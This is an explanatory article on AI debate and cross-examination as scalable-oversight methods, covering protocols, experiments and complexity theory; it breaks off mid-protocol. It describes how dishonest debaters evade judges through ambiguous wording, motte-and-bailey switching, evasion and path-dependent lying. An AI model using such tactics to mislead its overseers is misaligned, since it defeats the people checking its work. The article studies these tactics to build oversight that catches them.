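# Questioners, Defenders and Judges in AI Debate and Cross-Examination

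## What are debate and cross-examination for, and who does what?

AI debate and cross-examination are forms of scalable oversight, which means methods that help a supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system when that work is too difficult to check unaided. In a debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict decides which of them earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Cross-examination, which was added later, lets one debater question the other and show the answers to the judge.

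### An answer too big to check

Developers train many AI models by reward. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works when the score is trustworthy, as it is for a sum with a known result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an AI system writes large pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared body of code. Suppose the judge is an engineer who could not have written the change and has no time to read all of it, but still has to reward or reject it. Rewarding whatever looks right teaches the system to write code that looks right, whether or not it works.

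The same thing happens with people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, their account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, imagine hiring a physicist and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson. This scheme would pay the physicist for lazy and wrong answers. Reading more doesn't always help, either. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent doing a quantitative social science project. If the agent computes hundreds of subgroup statistics and writes up the most surprising one, the finished paper may be worthless even if every number in it is correct.

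In debate, a second AI system reviews the code for the engineer and gains by finding faults in it. Suppose the reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The system that wrote the code is now the defender, the participant who commits to an answer and must support it. It traces through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The engineer can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without having to understand the pull request.

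### The game of 2018

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

The last step makes the game zero-sum, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected this because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer from the second step.

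Training works by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results. Programs had already reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way. A beginner only has to beat another beginner, and every improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one couldn't refute.

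The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater who drops its answer loses, so Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through. This rule keeps the debate short. All the points and counterpoints about the two destinations form an enormous tree, and the judge sees one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree because an opponent who knew of a better objection would have used it.

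All of this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. There is some reason to expect the assumption to hold, since a liar has to defend every part of a false argument while the opponent needs to refute only one. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds is an empirical question and that the answer may differ between settings. They also listed ways it could fail. People tend to accept a false statement that they already believe, whatever the opponent says next. Training might also cycle, with both debaters learning honesty, then forgetting how to catch lies, so that lying becomes a winning strategy again. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and that trainers may have no grounds for assuming either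 condition.

### The digit experiment

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts that language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so the first test used pictures. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six randomly chosen bright pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose between the two digits, and the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates.

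Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but the liar's extra chances make the comparison fairer. The liar could try all nine false digits on each image and won if any one succeeded. Requiring the liar to name the false digit in advance helped the honest player considerably. When the liar could instead change its claim as pixels appeared, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. Successful lies clustered on eights and nines. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not show a dark spot where an eight would have been bright.

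The result is now mainly of historical interest. A search program played both debaters, trying out thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so neither debater learned anything, and the experimenters decided beforehand which one would be honest. The debaters could also reveal only true pixels, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can lie. The experiment did show that a debater who selects true evidence honestly can beat one who selects it to mislead, even when the judge is far too weak to do the job alone.

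### How a limited judge can settle very hard problems

The 2018 paper also contains a theorem in which a computer program H replaces the human judge. H reads the question and the statements and outputs yes or no. It must run in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and four of these classes are relevant here.

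- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.
- **NEXP** resembles NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and the checking may take exponential time.

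A judge who works alone can settle problems in P. A judge who hears one statement from one AI system can settle problems in NP, because the statement can be the proof. When an opponent, Bob, can reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement x such that the judge H answers yes for every reply y Bob could make: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that for every reply", the same pattern that describes a forced win in chess. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that fit this pattern are exactly those in PSPACE. The debaters explore the tree of possible debates, and H judges only the single line of play they produce.

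Suppose, for example, that the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. There are about 10³⁰ candidates, far too many for the judge to test. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the number in the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about a hundred rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime.

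Bob can pick the false half only if he knows the true counts, so the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It assumes that the judge, whose computing power is limited, never makes a mistake. Halving also fails for a random process, because Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues called the argument an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Li and colleagues recount that later theorists had to drop the assumption of unlimited computing power, because a debater with realistic limits can face a false argument whose flaw neither side can find.

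Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the protocol cannot inspect, because nobody can read a human judge's steps as they could a program's. A database can also be treated as an oracle. In formal proofs, the powerful participant who tries to convince the judge is called the prover, and the judge is called the verifier. Mathematicians have known for decades that one prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues explain that this proof fails when the computation consults an arbitrary oracle, but the debate theorem still holds. This is why the theory uses a second AI system. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends debate's reach to NEXP, if a debater may question earlier copies of its opponent that have no memory of the later argument.

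### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to test whether having an opponent helps. One expert, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters give the consultant the wrong answer to defend half of the time.

They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs set its reward. Raters who can't tell true from false will train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, and consultancy creates that failure deliberately. People also face this situation in everyday life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in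 the position of a consultancy judge.

Comparing debate with a consultant who must defend falsehoods half of the time may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead uses "open consultancy", in which the model argues for its own answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses another variant, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant has seen the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must therefore come from rebuttal.

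### Who does what

In the 2018 game, the two debaters have the same job. Most later protocols give them different jobs, and the names for these jobs vary from paper to paper.

A critic says whether the defender's answer is right and gives reasons. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the critic may agree with the defender. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have one model play both roles. If a share r of the judge's votes goes to the defender, the critic receives a reward of 1 − r, so a critic that truthfully confirms a correct answer can expect very little reward.

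"Cross-examination" has two meanings. Barnes and colleagues use it to mean ordinary questioning, which they adopted because dishonest debaters used ambiguous wording and decided what it meant only after seeing which part of their argument was under attack. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a procedure in which the defender writes out an entire computation, the opponent points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step, with no questions asked. The cross-examiner in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) has a similar role, and either accepts each claim or stops the debate to dispute it. Under both meanings, the cross-examiner is the defender's opponent and gains when the defender loses.

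A questioner does not have to be an opponent. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier questions a single prover and holds no view about the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, prover-estimator debate, is for arguments with flaws that are hard to locate. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator must give a probability for each.

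| Role | What it must assert | What earns it a reward | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | An answer, and support for whichever part comes under attack | A verdict in its favour | Its opponent, then the judge |
| Critic | Whether the defender's answer is right, and why | For Kenton and colleagues, the judge's votes against the defender | The judge, and the defender where the rules allow a rebuttal |
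| Cross-examiner | Nothing while it asks questions; in the formal versions, that a particular step or claim is wrong | The defender's defeat | The judge, who reads the answers or rules on the disputed point |
| Questioner with no position | Nothing | Nothing, for Guan and colleagues, whose verifier asks the questions | No other participant |
| Estimator | A probability for every subclaim | Probabilities that the prover cannot show to be too high or too low | The prover, and human judgement in the last round |
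| Judge | A verdict | Usually nothing; Michael and colleagues scored their human judges on the probability they gave the right answer, less a small penalty per round | Nobody during the debate; experimenters afterwards, if they know the right answer |

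## Why let a debater question earlier copies of its opponent?

Dishonest debaters often avoided defeat in practice, although in theory an opponent can beat them by pointing out the flaw in their argument. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people who understood physics debate in front of people who didn't. Each time they saw how dishonest debaters avoided defeat, they changed the rules. Through this work they developed cross-examination of an opponent's earlier copies as a remedy for ambiguous wording.

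### Physics experts in place of AI systems

The experts stood in for AI systems that know far more than their supervisors. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts.

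The team's first plan was more modest. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged the transcripts. The researchers meant to compare these verdicts with those of judges who had read nothing, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers then stopped looking for a small statistical advantage over a baseline and looked for rules that put a liar at an obvious disadvantage. The 90% target was a quick way to check whether they had found such rules.

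Good questions were hard to find. One about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, failed because videos showed what a slinky does but nobody on the team could explain why. A debater who knows an answer only from observation has no reasoning for the judge to examine. The team also screened judges with a test, described by Barnes and Christiano in *Debate update* (2020), that accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

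In free-text debates, the dishonest debater's main defence was to avoid answering. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand "density varying" and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. The debaters often repeated the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words.

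Dishonest debaters also won by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking the framework did worse than one who got to build a case first. Barnes told Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that closer reading wouldn't necessarily help the judge. Someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake doesn't know which mistake to look into.

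### One disputed claim at a time

The new rules divide the debate into rounds and have both debaters write at the same time, so that neither gains from going first or last. In each round, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total. Each then has another 250 characters to object to the other's claims or to how they fit together. Debaters either concede or challenge the objections they receive. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which one, to make the test as hard as possible. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

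The researchers told the judge to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. The judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on and look for evidence of a lie, which is much easier than weighing two large arguments against each other. Even if the assumption is false, honesty is still the best strategy as long as the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half of the time.

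Under earlier rules, one of the two debaters was picked at random to choose the next topic. The dishonest one could return to the same question again and again, and the debate might never reach a point that the judge could settle. Later rules let a debater give up a small part of its score to decide where the debate goes next. Barnes explained to Filan that the debaters know which mistake is real even though the judge doesn't, so an honest debater can give up points several times, expose the mistake and win the points back, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake.

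Barnes and Christiano also added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said. This gave the honest debater something to attack when every claim was true but the overall impression was false.

Claims about probability needed a different kind of score. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, an honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one might say 99.99%. The dishonest figure looks slightly better each time the event happens, which is 98 times in 100, so a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. The remedy was a proper scoring rule, which a debater maximises on average by stating the probability it believes. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't.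 Over 100 such events, it gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6.

### A claim with two meanings

Short rounds made it harder for debaters to be evasive but easier for them to be ambiguous. A debater can rarely define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, and a claim taken out of an argument loses the context that would have made its meaning clear.

Suppose the dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion, Y, by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. The wording of X is ambiguous. On one reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on the other, X implies Y but is false. When the opponent attacks either claim, the dishonest debater chooses the reading that makes that claim correct. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

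The judge can't rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. If a statement has only two readings, the opponent can ask which one the debater meant. The problem is serious when clearing up every meaning would take more text than the judge can read. At least two readings then always remain, and a dishonest debater can keep switching between them.

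Barnes and colleagues illustrate the problem using a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine.

1. The dishonest debater says that five of these primes are no larger than 10. The honest debater objects that only four are: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The next round is about this objection.
2. To defend the figure of five, the dishonest debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".
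3. Without cross-examination, the honest debater has to guess what "between" means. If they deny that there are two primes between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater can say that the range includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If they object that this counts 5 twice, the dishonest debater can say that the range starts after 5.
4. With cross-examination, the honest debater first questions a copy of the dishonest debater from just after the claim was made. They ask it to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10.
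5. The honest debater objects that this range contains only one prime, and shows the judge the question and answer. The judge looks at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and finds only 7.

If the copy had included 5 in the range, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

The same thing happened in real debates about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, floating in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces (pushes aside) more water, so water spills over the side. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water once the air has gone, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change. Honest debaters tried to explain the switch between these meanings to the judge, but this didn't work reliably within the character limit.

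Cross-examination makes the honest debater's job easier. If the copy says it meant only the ice, the honest debater replies that the ice can displace more without the total displacement increasing, so nothing has to spill. If the copy says it meant the ice and the air, the honest debater replies that the air escapes and doesn't sink.

### Questioning a copy that hasn't seen the attack

A debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. They pick an earlier claim, objection or answer and write a question of at most 200 characters. A copy of the author of that text, restored to the moment just after writing it, answers in at most 200 characters. The judge doesn't see the exchange, so it takes up the judge's time only if the debater quotes it. The debater may ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to quote. Making the copy is easy with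 a language model because the developer just deletes the later messages from the model's input.

Barnes told Filan that the first idea had been to make debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because a hostile opponent has too many possible lines of attack to prepare for. Christiano seems to have mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning an earlier copy of the debater, which would lack the knowledge the debater gained later. Under the resulting rule, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after making it, so the debater is committed to an answer to every possible question without having to write the answers down.

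An earlier copy of the defender doesn't know whether the questioner will attack claim X or the step from X to Y, so it can't adjust its answer to the attack. If the copies always give the same answer, the questioner attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If they answer at random, the questioner repeats the question until two answers conflict and shows both to the judge. If each copy chooses between two readings by tossing a fair coin, ten copies will all agree only about once in 500 attempts. If the copies usually give one answer but not always, the questioner can treat that answer as the defender's commitment.

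A copy can also be evasive. It may respond to a question about whether some claim C is true by saying that the question is badly framed. The opponent can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal. The defender then can't use C to support its argument, because the judge has seen it decline to say that C is true. Barnes and colleagues called their general argument "hand-wavy" and thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. They found the method promising in several practical examples but gave no success rate, so their evidence tells us much more about how dishonest debaters escape than about how often cross-examination stops them.

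*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls a broader version of this problem "path-dependent lying". A debate could take many paths, depending on which points the debaters pursue, and a dishonest debater can call a claim true on one path and false on another. In this version of cross-examination, a debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate, asks whether the claim is true or false, and carries the answer back into the main debate, where the opponent is penalised for contradicting it. A dishonest debater therefore loses the freedom to vary its answer by path, which an honest debater never had.

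### From PSPACE to NEXP

The 2018 PSPACE theorem relies on claims short enough for the judge to read. Counting primes meets this condition because each claim is a number.

A debate might instead be about a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the whole debate could describe. The program's state is the contents of its memory at a given moment. The dishonest debater claims that the program starts in state A, reaches state B halfway through and ends in state C, but C is wrong. If B were short enough to write out, the opponent could keep picking the faulty half, as in the count of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, until only one step was left.

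The debater can only describe B, though, not write it out. In the first round, the opponent can cope with this. One version of B follows from A, another leads to C, and the two differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1 in the program's memory). The opponent asks for that bit and challenges whichever half the answer makes false. From the second round onwards, the debater may also have only described the states at either end of the disputed stretch. Exponentially many versions of the middle state can fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many can fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. The opponent then can't find the faulty half with a polynomial number of questions.

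Cross-examination solves this by letting the opponent question copies of the defender from the start of the game. The opponent can ask such a copy for any bit of the state at any step. Suppose that for each bit, the copies give one value more than half of the time. These values make up an enormous table, and the opponent can argue as if the defender had written it all down. The opponent traces the error to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the defender's account of those bits matches the table, the judge can see that the step breaks the program's rules. If it doesn't, the opponent asks the early copies for the bit that differs, several times if necessary, and quotes the contradiction.

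Questioning separate copies lets debate reach NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. For example, a puzzle might have 2ⁿ blanks, each filled with a 0 or a 1, and a short program that generates an exponentially long list of rules, each restricting three blanks. The defender says the puzzle has a solution. If it has none, any way of filling in the blanks breaks at least one rule. The opponent names a rule that the defender's solution breaks and asks a different copy of the defender about each of the three blanks, and the judge checks the three values. A defender who knew the disputed rule could pick three values that satisfied it, but a copy that sees only one blank doesn't know the rule, so the copies have to answer from one complete solution or risk contradicting each other.

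Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines this kind of theoretical reach. A training method reaches a class if, for every problem in it, a polynomial-time judge has some strategy that makes every optimal model give the right answer. The judge only has to be right to trust the answer, given that the model is optimal, even if it can't check the answer itself. In the comments, one reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. If so, no real model will play optimally, and a proof about optimal play won't show that real models are safe. Another replied that the theory is an analogy, and that it is still useful to know where perfect training would lead.

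The NEXP proof still assumes unlimited computing power, which Barnes told Filan was "totally unreasonable". It also assumes that each debater can predict the other's answers. If only one phrase were ambiguous, the opponent could ask about it and then decide what to attack. With 2ⁿ states there are too many questions to ask, so the opponent must already know where the defender's table is wrong. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows, including how likely the other is to give each version of an answer that varies.

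But two copies defending opposite positions might each concentrate on their own position and learn little about the other's, as two copies of one person would if they were racing to solve different puzzles. Barnes described a stronger form of sharing to Filan, in which the debaters also share activations, the values a neural network computes as it works. One debater should then know what the other is planning to answer.

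### Experiments without copying people

Nobody can restore a human debater to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. The first is backtracking. If a debater gets an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round that the question was about. The other debater confirms the answer, and the debate continues from there, with the questioner free to make different moves. If a debate reaches the end without backtracking, both sides could predict every answer they wanted to use. Backtracking depends on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep sending the debate back.

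The second substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two, Alice and Bob, debate. Alice and Bob may write shared notes about what they mean, which the judge can't read. If Alice suspects that Bob's answer to a question depended on later events in the debate, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. Bob's answer should be recognisable if he has been adjusting it to suit the argument.

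The researchers hadn't tested this version, and readers soon found a problem with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version without the guess. The partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes, since their partner will have to explain what they meant.

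### Will training settle on honesty?

Under cross-examination, a dishonest defender needs to be unpredictable so that its opponent won't know which part of its argument to attack, but it also needs to agree with its own earlier copies so that the opponent can't quote a contradiction. Barnes and colleagues suspected that, because these needs conflict, the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would be content to keep. Training might then produce strange or unstable behaviour.

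Their illustration is a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or they lose, and they cannot secretly agree on a move. If both members of a team always play rock, the other team knows this and plays paper. If they choose at random, they make the same move only one time in three, and a team that always plays rock will usually beat them. Whatever strategy one team settles on, the other has a better strategy against it, and then the first team wants to change.

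Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, later argued that there is reason for optimism because rules that penalise inconsistency under cross-examination favour any debater that answers honestly, so training should encourage honesty. He was discussing an inventor who shows a box that supposedly produces electricity forever to a boss who knows no physics. A debater defending the box would be inconsistent, because in other contexts it would agree that such machines are impossible, as an honest debater would in every context.

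Shah's argument answers part of the worry about equilibrium. Honest copies that know the answer don't need to plan secretly in order to agree, and they lose nothing if the opponent predicts what they will say. The argument is less helpful early in training, when both debaters may be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no reason to become slightly less dishonest. One reader replied that if many debates end when someone catches a lie, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first. Shah's critic also asked how the rules should count contradictions. If several arguments depend on one claim, it isn't obvious whether changing that claim is one contradiction or several.

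A penalty for inconsistency also doesn't affect a debater that tells the same lie every time. The opponent still has to find the flaw in the lie, and Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build arguments whose flaw neither side could locate. Prover-estimator debate avoids such arguments, but it gives up the counterarguments that debaters made in the 2018 game. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether a better protocol could restore counterarguments and cross-examination while still avoiding arguments with hidden flaws.

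## How can a single challenge spare the judge the whole argument?

Barnes and colleagues had debaters question earlier copies of their opponent because nobody can write down the record of an exponentially long computation. But many useful computations are much shorter. If a program runs for a million steps, the defender can write out the result of every step, even though that is more than a judge will want to read. The defender can't change this account later, so the cross-examiner doesn't need to ask questions and only has to show the judge where the account goes wrong.

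### One faulty step

The formal version of cross-examination has three moves.

1. The defender, Alice, writes down the result of every step of the computation.
2. The cross-examiner, Bob, either accepts the record or names one step whose result doesn't follow from the earlier results that it uses.
3. The judge reads that step and those earlier results, and decides whether the step is correct.

Suppose Alice adds up a thousand invoices and writes down the running total after each one. Her final figure is £100 too high. Bob points to invoice 612, where the running total rises from £30,000 to £30,350 although the invoice is for £250. To check Bob's claim, the judge only has to read those three numbers and do one sum.

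If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be faulty, because correct steps from the correct starting point would lead to the correct answer. Every total after invoice 612 is wrong too, but each follows correctly from the one before, so Bob has to name the step where the error came in. If Alice's record is correct, any step Bob names will pass the check and she will win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, also analyse the older method of repeatedly picking the faulty half. In that method, the judge has to check every halfway state that Alice gives. For a program with a million steps and a million bits of memory, the judge would check about 20 states of a million bits each, whereas with cross-examination the judge reads only what one step uses.

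Their definition of cross-examination lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of either debater that can't communicate with each other. It also lets the judge read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. The three moves above need only this second permission.

### Counting what the judge reads

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They defined the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, in the worst case, for the honest debater to always be able to win. This count includes bits of both the question and the debate, and the judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The debate can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads are counted.

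They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. They prove that if a circuit with m gates solves a problem, the judge needs to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits.

In the proof, Alice argues that the circuit's output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate, and Bob replies with the number of one gate. The judge then reads three things:

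- the number of the gate, which takes log₂(m) bits
- the value that Alice gave for the gate, which is one bit
- the values of the gate's two inputs, which are two bits.

The judge knows the circuit, so it knows what kind of gate this is and what the gate should have produced. Bob wins if Alice's value is wrong. He also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice's value for it is 1, because she has then admitted that the output is 1. Otherwise, Alice wins. If the output really is 1, she must either write 1 at the final gate or get some gate wrong, so Bob can always point to a gate that makes him win.

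For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 + 1 + 2 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit's size adds one bit, so the judge reads about 33 bits for a billion gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare cross-examination with a game in which the debaters start at the final gate and work back towards the question, taking turns to choose which input to follow. The judge reads every choice and then the bit of the question where the path ends, so the number of bits read is the depth of the circuit plus one. This works well for shallow circuits, but if a million gates form a circuit 1,000 layers deep, the judge reads 1,001 bits in this game and 23 with cross-examination.

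### Having the debaters do the judge's work

The same method can shorten a debate that works but leaves the judge with too much to do. Suppose the judge has to read a long transcript and then do a long calculation to decide who won. Alice can instead do the calculation and write down every step, and Bob can point to a mistake. If the calculation takes m gates, the judge now reads only log₂(m) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the cross-examination lemma. Repeating it eventually stops helping, because each use adds three bits.

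The lemma leads to the main theorem, which states that the problems for which the judge needs to read O(log n) bits are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. O(log n) means at most some constant times the logarithm of the question's length, n. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the program a polynomial amount of advice, a string of bits that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

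One half of the proof starts from Irving and colleagues' theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. Because the judge runs in polynomial time, its calculation takes at most about nᶜ gates for some fixed power c. By the lemma, the judge reads about c·log₂(n) + 3 bits.

The other half shows that no harder problem can have a judge that reads so few bits. A judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can look in fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If ℓ is a·log₂(n), this is fewer than nᵃ places. The debaters can leave out any round that the judge never reads, since the honest one can imagine an arbitrary reply from its opponent and continue from there. What remains is a debate of polynomial length, and the advice string supplies a table of polynomial size that lists everything the judge might do.

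The same counting shows that the judge needs at least log₂(n) reads if the answer depends on every bit of the question, because each bit must be among the places where the judge might look. That is about 20 reads for a question of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their conclusion that around 20 is enough for a question of this size, however complex the problem, but their theorem allows for more. Its bound is 63 bits if the judge's calculation takes n³ gates.

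Computer scientists studied judges who read little of a debate long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) described a voter who hears only a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and showed that the right format would let the voter decide who had won. Drucker explains in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that their judge inspects a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question is. This is compatible with the 2026 result, which also counts the bits the judge reads from the question. Under that count, letting the judge toss coins hardly helps. A judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 reads when every bit of the question matters.

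It may be very hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more reads than this. If a problem in NP needed log₂(n) + 6 reads, the theorem would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best such lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite was about 5n gates.

Their results show that a judge can rule on a huge computation after reading very little of it, but not how much human effort a debate would take. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 only give the gate's location, and the judge then checks a single logical operation. In a debate about a contract or a scientific study, checking one step might mean reading a passage and forming an opinion about it.

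### When people disagree about a step

In their 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with the example of an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage matters, because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. They wanted a debate in which the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the document.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires that the honest debater be able to win with not much more computing than it would take to solve the problem alone, and that the judge do far less than that. The honest debater must be more likely to win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

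People often give different answers to the same question, so the protocol treats a human judgement as random. For example, if three quarters of people would say that a study has a clear methodological flaw, a person chosen at random would say so with probability 3/4. The judge can't look up the correct answer to a step like this, because there is only a probability of each answer.

A program has T steps of this kind, each of which produces one bit. Alice claims that the program outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes her claim. The debaters deal with one step in each round.

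1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that this step uses.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
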